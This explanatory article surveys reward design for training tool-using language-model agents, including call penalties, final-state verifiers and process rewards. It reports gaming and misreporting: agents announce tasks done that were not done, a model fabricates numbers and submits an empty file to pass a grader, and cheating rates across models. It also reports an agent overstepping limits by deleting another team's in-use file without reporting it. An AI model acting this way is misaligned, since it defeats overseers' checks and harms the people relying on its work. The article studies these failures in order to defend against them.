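Ye and colleagues' own method, CARE-PO, sets the target in advance. Before training, a judge model takes a recorded successful attempt at each task, reduces it to the essential steps and counts them. That count is the budget $B$. The cost of an attempt is then

$$u = \frac{N + N_{\text{repeat}}}{B} + (1 - E)$$

where $N_{\text{repeat}}$ is the number of calls that repeat an earlier one, so each repeat counts twice, and $E$ is the share of the necessary evidence that the agent found. A correct answer earns

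$$R = 1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1 - u)\big)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how steeply the reward falls as the cost rises. An agent that finds all the evidence within its budget has $u = 1$ and earns exactly 1. If the refund agent has a budget of three and adds three repeated lookups, $u$ rises to 3 and, with $\gamma = 1$, the reward falls to 0.52.

The evidence term stops lucky guesses from making careful attempts look wasteful. A correct guess with no calls has $N = 0$ but also $E = 0$, so its penalty is 1, the same as for an attempt that uses its whole budget. A failed attempt can earn partial credit for the evidence it found, but always less than any successful attempt earns.

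CARE-PO also adds the recorded successful attempt to every group. If all eight of the agent's own attempts make no calls and fail, they all score 0, and the agent would learn nothing from them under ordinary GRPO. The recorded success raises the group's average, so each failure gets a negative advantage.

None of the three CARE-PO runs collapsed. At the low-effort setting, which the user selects with a tag in the prompt, the 27-billion-parameter model made half as many calls on GAIA as before training, and its success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4%. The 9-billion-parameter model made 59% fewer calls, with no significant change in success. More than half of that reduction came from attempts that would otherwise have reached the 20-call limit.

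CARE-PO still removes some calls that the agent needs. The judge labeled 21% of the calls removed from the 9-billion-parameter model's attempts as necessary. On 2Wiki, another set of questions that combine several facts, CARE-PO reduced that model's success rate from 75.8% to 63.2%, while OTC-PO reduced it to 70.6%. It's unclear which part of CARE-PO prevents the collapse, because Ye and colleagues didn't test it without the fixed budget or the recorded attempt. And OTC-PO collapsed in only one of three runs, so chance could explain some of the difference.

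### Asking a judge whether a call was needed

Yang and colleagues nearly eliminated the needless searches by penalizing each one. A small language model, GPT-5 Nano, classifies each call as necessary or unnecessary based on the question, the tool and the agent's input. Each unnecessary call carries a 0.5-point penalty. After training with this penalty, the agent's search rate on GSM8K problems with the web-index cue was 0.2%, compared with 40.1% without it, and its accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 83.0%.

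The published results for the penalty cover only maths problems, where the agent never needs to search, so they don't show whether it still searches for facts it doesn't know. It may not, because the judge's instructions define a call as necessary only if "a competent model" could not answer without it. A competent model may know facts that the agent being trained does not, so the penalty could apply to searches the agent needs.

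The penalty is also large. An agent earns 1 point for completing the refund, but it loses that point if the judge wrongly labels two of its three calls unnecessary, and then it scores no higher than an agent that did nothing. The judge is given neither the result of the call nor the rest of the attempt, so it could easily label reading the shop's refund policy unnecessary. A smaller penalty would reduce the damage from such mistakes.

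### Half credit for avoidable calls

*AdaVDR* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) rewards avoidable calls less instead of penalizing them. Its agent answers questions about videos by finding the right moment and then searching the web. On top of the reward for a correct answer, its calls can earn credit for leading to a correct clue, but only the first time the agent finds it.

Zhang and colleagues give a call full credit if the model could not have got the information without it, and half credit if it could. To find out, they skip the call and ask the current version of the model for the information directly. This avoids the problem with Yang and colleagues' judge because it tests what the model itself can do at that point in training. Zhang and colleagues tried several values for the reduced credit on two tests, VideoDR (100 questions) and VDR-EE (250 questions).

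| Credit for an avoidable call | VideoDR accuracy | VideoDR calls | VDR-EE accuracy | VDR-EE calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61.0% | 9.10 | 50.8% | 10.50 |
| 0.3 | 63.0% | 9.55 | 52.4% | 11.05 |
| 0.4 | 64.0% | 10.10 | 54.0% | 11.65 |
| 0.5 | 66.0% | 10.67 | 55.2% | 12.26 |
| 0.6 | 62.0% | 11.75 | 52.0% | 13.40 |
| 1 (no reduction) | 59.0% | 12.67 | 52.0% | 14.43 |

(Zhang and colleagues give the last row in turns, so its call counts leave out the final turn, in which the agent answers.)

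The number of calls rises steadily with the credit, while accuracy on both tests peaks at a credit of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a lower credit weakens the reward for calls that return correct evidence, and that a higher one encourages redundant calls. The differences are small, since the drop from 66% to 62% on VideoDR is four questions, but it is reassuring that both tests peak at the same credit.

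Reducing the credit also cut the share of redundant calls on VideoDR from 45.4% to 23.8%. The agent still makes far more calls than the untrained model, which averaged about four per question on that test. But accuracy rose from 37% to 66%, so the increase in calls is not inflation.

Even so, an avoidable call that finds a new clue still adds to the reward, and a call that finds nothing does not directly reduce it. The only deterrents are the 0.5-point penalty for reaching the turn limit and the risk that a bad result leads to a wrong answer. In the last training batches for which Zhang and colleagues report credits, 68% of calls still earned none.

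### A perfect score for using no tools

The model in *S1-VL* gave up its tools even though the original reward didn't charge for the first call. That reward was

$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{con}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{tool}}$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and $r_{\text{con}}$ measures consistency. The tool score $r_{\text{tool}}$ was 1 for an attempt with no calls or one call and fell with each further call.

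The consistency score seems to have created the pressure to drop the first call. For an attempt without tools, a judge only checks that the reasoning leads to the answer. If the model crops the image, the judge also checks that the last crop shows enough to answer the question, and the score is the average of the two checks. A crop could therefore only lower the score of an answer that was already correct and well reasoned. *S1-VL* reports that answering directly was also more stable early in training.

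The revised reward splits the weight of 0.2 equally between the corrected tool score and the bonus for making at least one call. The table compares the two rewards for a correct answer with sound reasoning.

| What the model does | Original reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without tools | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Makes one useful crop | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Makes one useless crop | 0.85 | 0.85 |

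Under the original reward, a useless crop scored 0.15 points less than no crop. Under the revised reward, it scores 0.05 more, which encourages the model to crop every image, including those it can read at full size. This works against the training data, in which the developers converted examples where cropping added little into examples without tools, so that the model would learn when it needs to crop.

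It is also unclear whether a wrong answer can earn the bonus. According to the written description, a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to zero, but the printed formula has no such condition. If the developers used the formula as printed, one call adds 0.2 points to a wrong answer too.

*S1-VL* cites more stable reward curves as support for the revision, but the two formulas score the same behaviour differently. A better test would be to count the model's calls on questions it can answer without a crop.

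## Final-state verifiers: checking what the agent left behind

Bonuses and penalties both adjust the reward for each tool call, and a developer can easily make that adjustment too large or too small. A final-state verifier checks the records the agent leaves behind, so it needs no per-call adjustment.

### From reset to reward

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test environment for agents that handle customer-service and office requests. Every attempt goes through the same steps:

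1. The program restores the task's database to its starting state.
2. The agent works in its own isolated copy, where it calls tools and talks to a simulated customer.
3. When the attempt ends, the program compares the records with the starting state and lists the changes.
4. Checks written for that task examine the final records, the list of changes and, on some tasks, the agent's last message.
5. The agent earns 1 if every check passes and 0 if any check fails.

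A second language model plays the customer. It has information that the agent must ask for, such as an email address, and is instructed not to make any up.

Without the reset and the isolation, an agent could be rewarded for work it didn't do. If one attempt at the refund task creates the refund and the next attempt starts from the same database, the second agent could do nothing and still pass.

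Li and colleagues write the verdict as a product:

$$V(x,\rho) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i(s_T, e, \rho)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $\rho$ the trajectory, $s_T$ the final state and $e$ the list of changes. Each of the $m$ checks $c_i$ returns 1 or 0, so a single failed check makes the reward 0.

The refund task needs two checks. Let $c_1$ be 1 if the correct refund exists and $c_2$ be 1 if nothing else has changed. The last column of the table shows what each attempt would receive with a reward of 1 for success and a bonus of 0.1 per call.

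| Attempt | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Verdict | Reward with call bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates the refund in four calls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Looks up the order 14 times, no refund | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Creates the refund in four calls but overwrites the address | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Looks up the order 14 times, then creates the refund | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

The first two attempts earn the same reward under the call bonus, but the verifier gives the first a 1 and the second a 0, and more lookups cannot change that difference. The verifier also gives the last attempt a 1, despite its wasted lookups.

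Multiplying the scores from the checks also matters. If the reward were their average, the agent that looked up the order 14 times would earn half a point for leaving the other records alone.

### What tau-bench and AppWorld contributed

ThinkingBox builds on two benchmarks from 2024. In tau-bench, an agent talks to a simulated user and has to follow a written policy, and the score depends on the database's final state. The benchmark also runs each task several times to measure how reliably an agent can repeat a success. AppWorld tests agents that operate simulated apps by writing code. Its tests accept different ways of completing a task but check for changes that the task didn't call for.

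Li and colleagues rate tau-bench's checks for side effects as only partial. AppWorld has full checks but no conversation with a user. ThinkingBox has both. It compares the whole final database with an expected version, first by hash and then field by field, so its developers don't have to anticipate every unwanted change.

Side-effect checks also catch extra calls that change the records, such as one that creates a duplicate support ticket, but not repeated lookups.

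The drawback is that each task can have only one correct final state. Li and colleagues excluded tasks with several defensible resolutions, although much real office work consists of such tasks.

### Failures that look finished

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. A grader that read only the conversation might well pass it.

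Li and colleagues measured how often this happens. They wrote 507 tasks set in five fictional businesses (a shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, and the support desks of a bank and a consulting firm) and had 18 models attempt each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 66.5% of its attempts.

They then checked whether simpler signals would have caught the failures of 12 of the models. The table shows how many of the 79,853 failed attempts each signal would have counted as successes.

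| Signal | Failed attempts that pass it |
|---|---|
| The last message announces completion and asks no question | 84.9% |
| The agent also made at least one call that changes records | 80.9% |
| The last tool result also contains no explicit error | 67.2% |

These figures cover only failures, so they don't directly show how bad a reward each signal would make. Of the 121,680 attempts, 41,827 succeeded, and 53,697 failed but still passed the strictest signal. At least 56% of the attempts that signal would reward are failures, even if every success also passed.

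The database comparison shows what went wrong. In 43.3% of failures the agent made a change that it shouldn't have, and in 25.4% a required change was missing. A wrong value in some field was more common than either, at 77.6%. (An attempt can have more than one of these faults.)

Li and colleagues also sorted failures by what happened in the trajectory. These are averages over 14 models, with an example of each type:

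| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool problem the agent didn't recover from | 79.9% | A tool refused to upgrade an employee's access, and the agent told the employee it was done |
| Wrong change | 10.3% | The agent granted a third payment extension to a customer who was allowed two |
| Incomplete resolution | 7.0% | The agent marked a delayed parcel's ticket as solved and stopped in mid-sentence |
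| No change made | 2.9% | The agent reported on a missing parcel but didn't put its ticket on hold, as the policy required |

The sorting program tries the labels in a fixed order, starting with tool problems. Some attempts in the largest group therefore also went wrong in other ways, so 79.9% isn't necessarily the share of failures that tool errors caused.

In the payment extension case, the agent looked up the customer's history, which already showed two extensions, and granted another. Every call was valid and ran without an error, so a reward for valid calls would have credited all of them, including the one that broke the rule.

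Asking the agent whether it has finished isn't much better. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten command-line agents. The researchers identified when each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the environment as it was then, and ran the official evaluator on it. The agents then checked their own work 99.5% of the time, but they caught only 61.4% of the wrong solutions. When an agent's check found no error, the solution was right just 51.5% of the time.

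### Training on the verdict

Microsoft also used the verdict as a reward. Its researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with GRPO for 50 steps and paid nothing for calls or intermediate progress. The 187 training tasks had different tools, policies and types of business from the 507 test tasks. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports these results on the test tasks, with 20 attempts at each:

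| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks passed on all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |
| Estimated cost per successful attempt | $0.177 | $0.139 |

The model improved in all five businesses, with gains ranging from 3.9 points in the shop to 14.5 at the bank's support desk. In one task, a hotel guest asks for a cheaper room, and the policy requires a manager's approval first. The model changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts before training and in none afterwards.

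Li and colleagues estimate that the untrained model would pass 10.93% of tasks 20 times out of 20, or about 55 tasks, although it actually did so on 38. Their estimate is higher because they raise the share of attempts that passed on each task to the 20th power and average the results, so tasks the model sometimes failed still count in part. A task with 19 passes counts as $0.95^{20}$, or 0.36 of a task, and one with 18 passes counts as 0.12. These fractions add about 17 tasks to the total.

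Li and colleagues chose this estimate because a plain count gives no credit for near misses and so can't distinguish between weak models. They acknowledge that it is biased. The 107 is a plain count, so 38 is the right number to compare it with.

Li and colleagues report an average of 12.11 calls per attempt for the untrained model, 3.78 of which changed records, but their table of call counts omits the trained model. That omission limits what we can learn from the result about tool-call inflation.

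The costs suggest, indirectly, that the number of calls did not rise much. Multiplying the cost per success by the pass rate gives the cost per attempt, which fell from about 9.2 cents to 8.4 cents. Microsoft estimated both from token counts at the same prices. Because the model rereads the growing conversation at every turn, a large rise in calls would probably have increased the cost. Shorter reasoning could still have offset a small rise.

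This is decent evidence that a final-state verifier can train an agent without a tool-use bonus, and weaker evidence that such training doesn't inflate tool calls. Microsoft didn't train the same model with a different reward for comparison. Li and colleagues also list step 50 as the run's best checkpoint, and if they picked it by its score on the test tasks, the true gain is a little smaller. Two other Qwen models also improved with lighter training on the same kind of reward. One rose from 32.94% to 53.17%, and a much smaller one rose from 5.65% to 13.33%.

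### When the right result is no change

Sometimes an agent should leave the records unchanged, such as when a customer asks for a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow. If the verifier checks only that the database hasn't changed, the agent can pass by doing nothing, by looking up the order 14 times, or by promising a refund that it never issues.

This can make inaction pay. Suppose a share $q$ of the training tasks are of this kind. An agent that never changes anything earns $q$ on average. An agent that makes a proper attempt completes a share $p$ of the other tasks and correctly refuses a share $r$ of these, so it earns $(1-q)p + qr$. Doing nothing pays better when

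$$q(1-r) > (1-q)p$$

Suppose 30% of refund requests are ineligible, and an agent early in training completes 10% of the eligible refunds and wrongly grants half of the ineligible ones. Its average reward is 0.22, but it would get 0.30 by doing nothing.

GRPO reduces the problem because it compares attempts at the same task, and on a genuine refund an idle attempt can never outscore a successful one. But an agent this early in training will often fail all eight attempts at a genuine refund and learn nothing from them. It is still rewarded for doing nothing on ineligible requests, so it could learn to do nothing for customers who are owed money too.

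The usual remedy is to require a correct refusal to leave a record, such as a note on the ticket explaining the decision. ThinkingBox's reviewers required every task's checks to reject an agent that does nothing. In the hotel task, the model left the booking alone in all 20 attempts after training but passed only 19, because in one it failed to add a tag required in the final records.

The weakest model's score suggests that the rule was effective. MiniMax-M2.5 passed 0.19% of its attempts and failed every attempt at 504 of the 507 tasks. A very poor agent would probably have scored higher if many tasks could be passed by doing nothing. This evidence is indirect, though, because the model made an average of 1.63 record-changing calls per attempt. Developers can test for the problem directly, with little compute, by running a program that makes no calls on every task and repairing any task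 it passes.

### What the checks leave out

Microsoft warns that a final-state verifier rewards only what its checks cover. On 477 of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks, the checks cover only the database, so an agent could create the right refund, tell the customer that the shop had refused it, and still pass.

For the other 30 tasks, a judge model also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's last message, such as whether it revealed confidential information about a hotel. Li and colleagues didn't extend this to every task because a judge's varying answers would make the verdict less consistent.

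The final records may also not show how the agent reached its decision. For example, a refund agent is supposed to read the policy first, but if the order happens to be eligible, an agent that never opened the policy leaves the same records as one that read it. Li and colleagues removed checks that depend on the sequence of calls because those checks would reject other valid sequences.

If most of the training orders are eligible, the agent may well learn to skip reading the policy and grant every refund. Adding ineligible orders that look similar would lower the reward for doing so. A developer could also block the refund tool until the agent has opened the policy.

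A verifier can also fail an agent that did nothing wrong, because the simulated customer made an error. Li and colleagues had two judge models review 19,390 of the customer's messages, and the judges flagged 6.3% for containing an unsupported or contradictory claim. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they examined and found no problems in a sample of unflagged messages, so the true rate is probably lower.

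The flags covered 0.4% of messages in conversations with one model and 23.9% in conversations with another. The way an agent asks questions may therefore affect how often the customer makes something up, which in training would add more noise to some agents' rewards than to others'.

Technical failures are easier to handle. If the database times out, a score of 0 would teach the agent to avoid whatever it was doing. Microsoft's researchers replaced groups lost to system errors in their main training run instead of scoring them. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes the same rule for a version of ThinkingBox that other developers can train on. That version reports technical failures separately from failed tasks.

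### When every attempt fails

When every attempt in a group fails, the group is useless to GRPO, but the developer has still paid for eight full conversations with a simulated customer.

Microsoft dealt with this by choosing its training tasks carefully. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, first attempted each candidate task to check that it was solvable. The untrained Qwen model then tried each one several times. From $k$ successes in $n$ tries, the researchers estimated the model's true success rate as a probability distribution,

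$$\text{Beta}\left(k + \tfrac{1}{2},\; n - k + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

They divided the possible success rates into five bands and put each task in the band with the largest share of this distribution. A task with three successes in eight tries, for instance, goes in the band from 0.08 to 0.40, which contains 54% of the distribution. Microsoft kept tasks in the three middle bands, which run from 0.08 to 0.90, and dropped those that the model nearly always failed or nearly always passed.

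Some groups in the remaining pool still provide no training signal because all eight attempts get the same score. This happens less than 2% of the time at a success rate of 40%, but about half the time at 8%. The researchers therefore also replaced such groups during training, as DAPO does.

This makes training efficient, but it leaves out tasks that the model can't yet do. That may be partly why the trained model passed many more tasks on every attempt but slightly fewer on at least one attempt. Microsoft interprets the change as sharpening, in which training makes approaches that already work more likely and some rarely used ones disappear. Partial credit for the checks the model passes might help it learn from the tasks left out.

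### Exploiting the verifier

An agent can also earn the reward by attacking the verifier instead of doing the task. It has little opportunity to do this if its only tools look up orders and create refunds, but an agent with a command line may be able to read or even change the grading program.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests how often models take such opportunities. The tasks involve processing data, analyzing logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged files. Every task can be solved honestly, but shortcuts are also available because the agent can read folders containing some of the grading material. In one attempt, a model worked out that the submission check required only certain files and numbers, so it invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty file.

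The share of attempts with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, whereas V3's later training relied mainly on examples. The gap between them fits the idea that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

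Thaman then hardened the environment by moving grading material out of the agent's reach, protecting the evaluation files, tightening the rules for valid output and verifying intermediate steps. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the protections didn't interfere with legitimate solutions.

Exploits became more common when the tasks were harder. Thaman made versions with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts, and the median number of calls in an honest solution rose from 12 to 23. The exploit rate went up for all 13 models, reaching 22.3% for R1-Zero. The two Claude models went from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%, though increases that small could be due to chance.

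This matters for training because developers tend to choose tasks that the model often fails, as Microsoft did. The model may be most likely to try an exploit on these tasks, and GRPO would reinforce any exploit that worked. ThinkingBox reduces the risk by keeping the expected records and the grading code away from the agent.

Thaman's models date from 2024 and 2025. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, covers newer ones. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The table combines rates from Gray Swan, Faisal, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами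 набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same tests.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates aren't comparable with Thaman's, because the tasks differ and Gray Swan's definition is broader. They also describe finished models rather than behavior during training. Still, the rates vary widely, and a developer who starts from a model near the bottom of the table should expect it to find gaps in a verifier sooner.

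One of Gray Swan's scenarios shows how a gap in a verifier's checks can amount to an exploit. As Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A verifier that measured only free space would have given the agent full marks, but one that also checked the other teams' files would have given it zero.

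## Process rewards: scoring steps without paying for their number

A final-state verifier gives a whole attempt one score, so it can't separate an agent's good steps from its bad ones. Suppose the refund agent finds the right order, reads the policy and then refunds the wrong amount. The attempt scores 0, and training can make all three calls less likely, including the two that were correct. When an attempt succeeds, training also reinforces any needless lookups in it.

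Developers use process rewards to fix both problems. The score for a step can come from a trained model, a language-model judge, a fixed rule or a change in the environment.

| Source of the score | Example in the refund task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reward model | Predicts whether a lookup was useful, based on labelled examples | Can be wrong about behaviour unlike its examples |
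| Language-model judge | Decides whether the agent checked the policy properly | The agent can learn what persuades it |
| Fixed rule | Flags the third identical lookup in a row | Misses padding that doesn't fit the rule |
| Change in the environment | Gives credit when the refund record appears | Gives no credit for lookups, which change nothing |

### A reward model for tool calls

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, trained a small language model to score each call an agent makes. In one of their examples, an agent is asked to name a French nobleman's paternal grandfather. It sensibly searches for the man's father first and finds his name, but then gives that name as its answer. An outcome reward penalizes the search along with the wrong answer.

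To produce the training data, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, answered questions with a search tool and then labelled every call. A call gets 1 for necessity if it helps the agent make progress, and 1 for quality if its arguments are sensible. The call's score is the product of the two labels, so a well-written search for something the agent already knows scores 0. The reward model, which has 3 billion parameters, learned to predict this score by training on 10,000 labelled attempts. Human annotators checked 100 attempts and found both kinds of label to be 89% accurate.

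With PPO, and leaving aside discounting, the agent's total reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + 0.05\sum_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the predicted score of call $i$, between 0 and 1. Each further call that the reward model approves adds to the total. But the agent has at most five rounds of searching, so its calls can add no more than 0.25, and a wrong answer can't outscore a right one.

Ma and colleagues compared this reward with one for correct answers alone, using two model sizes and two algorithms on both search questions and maths problems. The call scores raised average accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 1.2 to 2.2 points. Any one gain that small could be chance, but all eight are unlikely to go the same way by chance.

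The necessity label kept the number of calls down. The table shows versions of the 3-billion-parameter search agent trained with PPO.

| What the call reward measures | Searches per question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No call reward | not given | 32.8% |
| Quality only | 3.96 | 31.1% |
| Necessity only | 2.82 | 32.3% |
| Both | 2.75 | 34.9% |

The agent trained on quality alone made almost exactly four searches on every set of questions, whether they needed one fact or several. Four was probably the maximum, since the final answer seems to take up the fifth round. A well-written search earns credit for quality even if it repeats an earlier one. SEARL has the same weakness because it gives credit for any call that executes. The agent trained on both labels averaged from 2.37 searches on the simplest questions to 3.35 on harder ones.

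This is good evidence that a process reward can cause tool-call inflation. The call count for the agent with no call reward is missing, but Ma and colleagues report that their full method didn't significantly increase calls over answer-only training. If that is right, scoring quality alone added about one search per question and lowered accuracy.

Raising the weight on the call scores from 0.05 to 0.3 cut accuracy to 30.6%, below that of the agent with no call reward. At the higher weight, an agent can earn up to 1.2 points for four approved searches followed by a wrong answer, but only 1 point for a correct answer without searching.

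In one example, two agents had to determine whether an airport in Pennsylvania and one in Puerto Rico are in the same country. The agent trained without the reward model searched for each airport, then searched twice more with nearly the same query, and answered "Tasman Sea". The agent trained with the full method, which includes the reward model, searched for each airport once and answered "Yes".

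### When call scores teach an agent to stop calling

When Ma and colleagues first combined the same reward model with GRPO, the model being trained learned to make too few calls. They had compared each call's score with the average for all calls in the group. Later calls tend to score lower because they build on earlier mistakes, so a third or fourth call usually scored below average, and the model learned to avoid making them.

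Suppose first calls score 0.9 on average, second calls 0.7 and third calls 0.5. The overall average is 0.7, so a typical third call looks bad. The solution was to compare each call only with others at the same position in the sequence. The average number of calls per question rose from 2.36 to 2.72, and in a separate comparison accuracy rose from 41.2% to 42.5%.

Comparing calls turn by turn also removes the reward for length. The scores at each turn average zero across the attempts that reach it, so an extra call earns a positive score only if it is better than the average call at that turn.

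Ma and colleagues divide the call scores by their standard deviation before multiplying them by a weight, which is 0.01 for GRPO. This order preserves the weight's effect even when every attempt fails. In the earlier example of four failed refunds, the developer added the small bonus to the reward before the division, so GRPO cancelled the effect of its small size.

### Sum, mean and minimum

How step scores are combined can matter as much as the scores themselves. Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to any order lookup or policy check that runs properly, and 0.8 to the refund, because refunds go wrong more often. In the last row, the model is better at spotting repeated steps and gives them 0.2.

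| Attempt | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the order, reads the policy, creates the refund | 2.6 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| Looks up the order 14 times, no refund | 12.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Looks up the order once and gives up | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Looks up the order 14 times, repeats scored at 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

When step scores are summed, the padded failure gets almost five times as much reward as the success. It still gets more when the model gives the repeated calls low positive scores, because 13 of them add up. Scoring useless calls at zero or below would prevent this.

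The mean and the minimum give the same result for one lookup as for 14, so they don't reward length. But with both, giving up early scores higher than creating the refund, because the agent can stop before any step that might score badly.

Padding can also raise the mean somewhat, because extra good steps dilute a bad one, just as repeating a good crop could raise the reward in *FaithEyes*. Using the minimum step score prevents this, because adding steps can never raise it.

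Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared sums with minimums in training. Their models solve maths problems in writing, without tools, and a reward model trained on human labels scores each step of the solution. To use the minimum, they replace each step's score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

where $T$ is set to 0.1. This gives nearly all the weight to the worst step. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, for instance, become three numbers that add up to about 0.2. Training then treats the worst step, and the steps that led to it, as responsible for the result.

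The table shows what happened to a model with 7 billion parameters. The scores are averages over five maths tests.

| Reward | Course of training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 39.5 |
| Sum of step scores | Collapsed at step 25 | about 30 at step 80 |
| Minimum of step scores | Stable for over 200 steps, hacked at step 270 | 49.3 |
| Correct answers only | Stable | 48.3 |
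| Minimum, plus correct answers for 10% of problems | Stable | 53.3 |

When step rewards were summed, the model learned to write steps that planned a solution without ever solving the problem. The reward model gave planning high scores, while solution steps could be wrong. This resembles the agent that keeps looking up the order and never attempts the refund, which it could get wrong. Even with correct answers added for 10% of the problems, training with the sum also collapsed at step 25.

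The minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. In every run without correct answers, the model eventually replaced its solutions with irrelevant text, such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing. The reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless first step can't reflect that no solution follows.

Cheng and colleagues also found that a badly chosen baseline can bias the model against long solutions. One such baseline penalized responses with more steps, and the model learned to put everything into a single enormous step. An agent under similar pressure might pack many tool calls into one script, which would lower its call count without reducing the work.

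The gain from the 10% of correct answers is less impressive than the averages suggest, because nearly all of it comes from one test, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. Scores on the other four barely changed. The stability of the run is more persuasive. Models trained with step scores also needed only about 30% as many steps to match the accuracy of those trained on correct answers alone.

Summing scores was disastrous here but not for Ma and colleagues. Their sum of call scores is small, and a limit of five rounds keeps it from growing. They also score whether calls are necessary, and every question has a correct answer to check against.

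In *DeepAgent*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report success with an uncapped sum. Their agent earns 1 point for each correct call, plus some credit for compressing its memory efficiently. They subtract the group's average and apply the result only to the text of the calls and memory operations, not to the rest of the agent's reasoning. Removing this separate credit lowered the average score on four tests from 48.1 to 46.1.

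In theory, the formula strongly favours attempts with many calls. If one attempt makes 12 correct calls and the group averages four, the text of its calls gets an advantage of +8, far more than success can add if it is worth 1 point. The effect of padding depends on what counts as a correct call. If each call has to match a different step in a reference solution, padding earns nothing, but if a call only has to run properly, the agent can earn a point for every repeat. The comparison covers scores, not call counts, so it doesn't show whether the agent padded its attempts.

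### Scoring stages and calls in Lean4AgenticRL

A long software task may need dozens of calls, and it's hard to tell what each one contributed. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) therefore score whole stages of the work. Their agent first explores the task and writes a plan. For a software bug, the plan might be to find the cause, reproduce the fault, fix it, test the fix and submit the change. Another language model translates the plan into Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, and states what must be true at the end of each stage.

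After the attempt, a language model assigns each step to a stage. Ordinary code checks the conditions it can, and a language-model judge decides the rest. Lean checks how these judgments combine, but it can't guarantee that the judge's decisions are correct.

Each attempt receives three kinds of score:

- The outcome score is 1 if the task's own tests pass and −1 if they don't.
- The stage score is 1 if the agent met the stage's conditions and −1 if it didn't.
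- The tool-call score is −1 for a step that looks like padding and 0 for any other step.

Wang and colleagues worried that an agent would learn to satisfy the judge with empty actions. For example, if a stage requires repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, the agent could run the same test several times without changing anything. The tool-call score uses six fixed rules to flag such behaviour. They cover the third identical command in a row, commands that do nothing, commands or scripts that only print fixed text, steps with no action, and commands repeated within a stage when nothing has changed.

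They never give a positive score for a tool call, so an agent can't earn more by making extra calls that pass the rules. The refund agent's repeated lookups would break at least one rule. The agent might still avoid this by varying each lookup slightly, for instance by searching first by order number and then by email address.

The stage score counts for 0.5 points in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one. A flagged step scores −1 or its unflagged score, whichever is lower. The possible rewards for a step are:

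| Step | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Stage completed, step not flagged | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| Stage not completed, step not flagged | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| Stage completed, step flagged | −1 | −1 |
| Stage not completed, step flagged | −1 | −1.2 |

These rewards apply only when none of the attempts in a group succeed or when at least 75% do. In those groups, the outcome alone gives little or no information about which attempt was better. In all other groups, every step gets the outcome score.

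The rules fail to penalize some padding. In a failed attempt, every step in an uncompleted stage scores −1.2, whether or not it is flagged. When half the attempts succeed, for example, the tool-call score isn't used, so a successful attempt can repeat its tests without penalty.

### Does the cap survive when every attempt fails?

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the effect of the 0.2-point limit on stage scores in failed attempts. Suppose all the attempts in a group fail, and half the steps in the testing stage belong to attempts that completed that stage. Those steps get a reward of −0.8, and the others get −1.2. The average is −1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If the limit were 0.02, the advantages would be the same.

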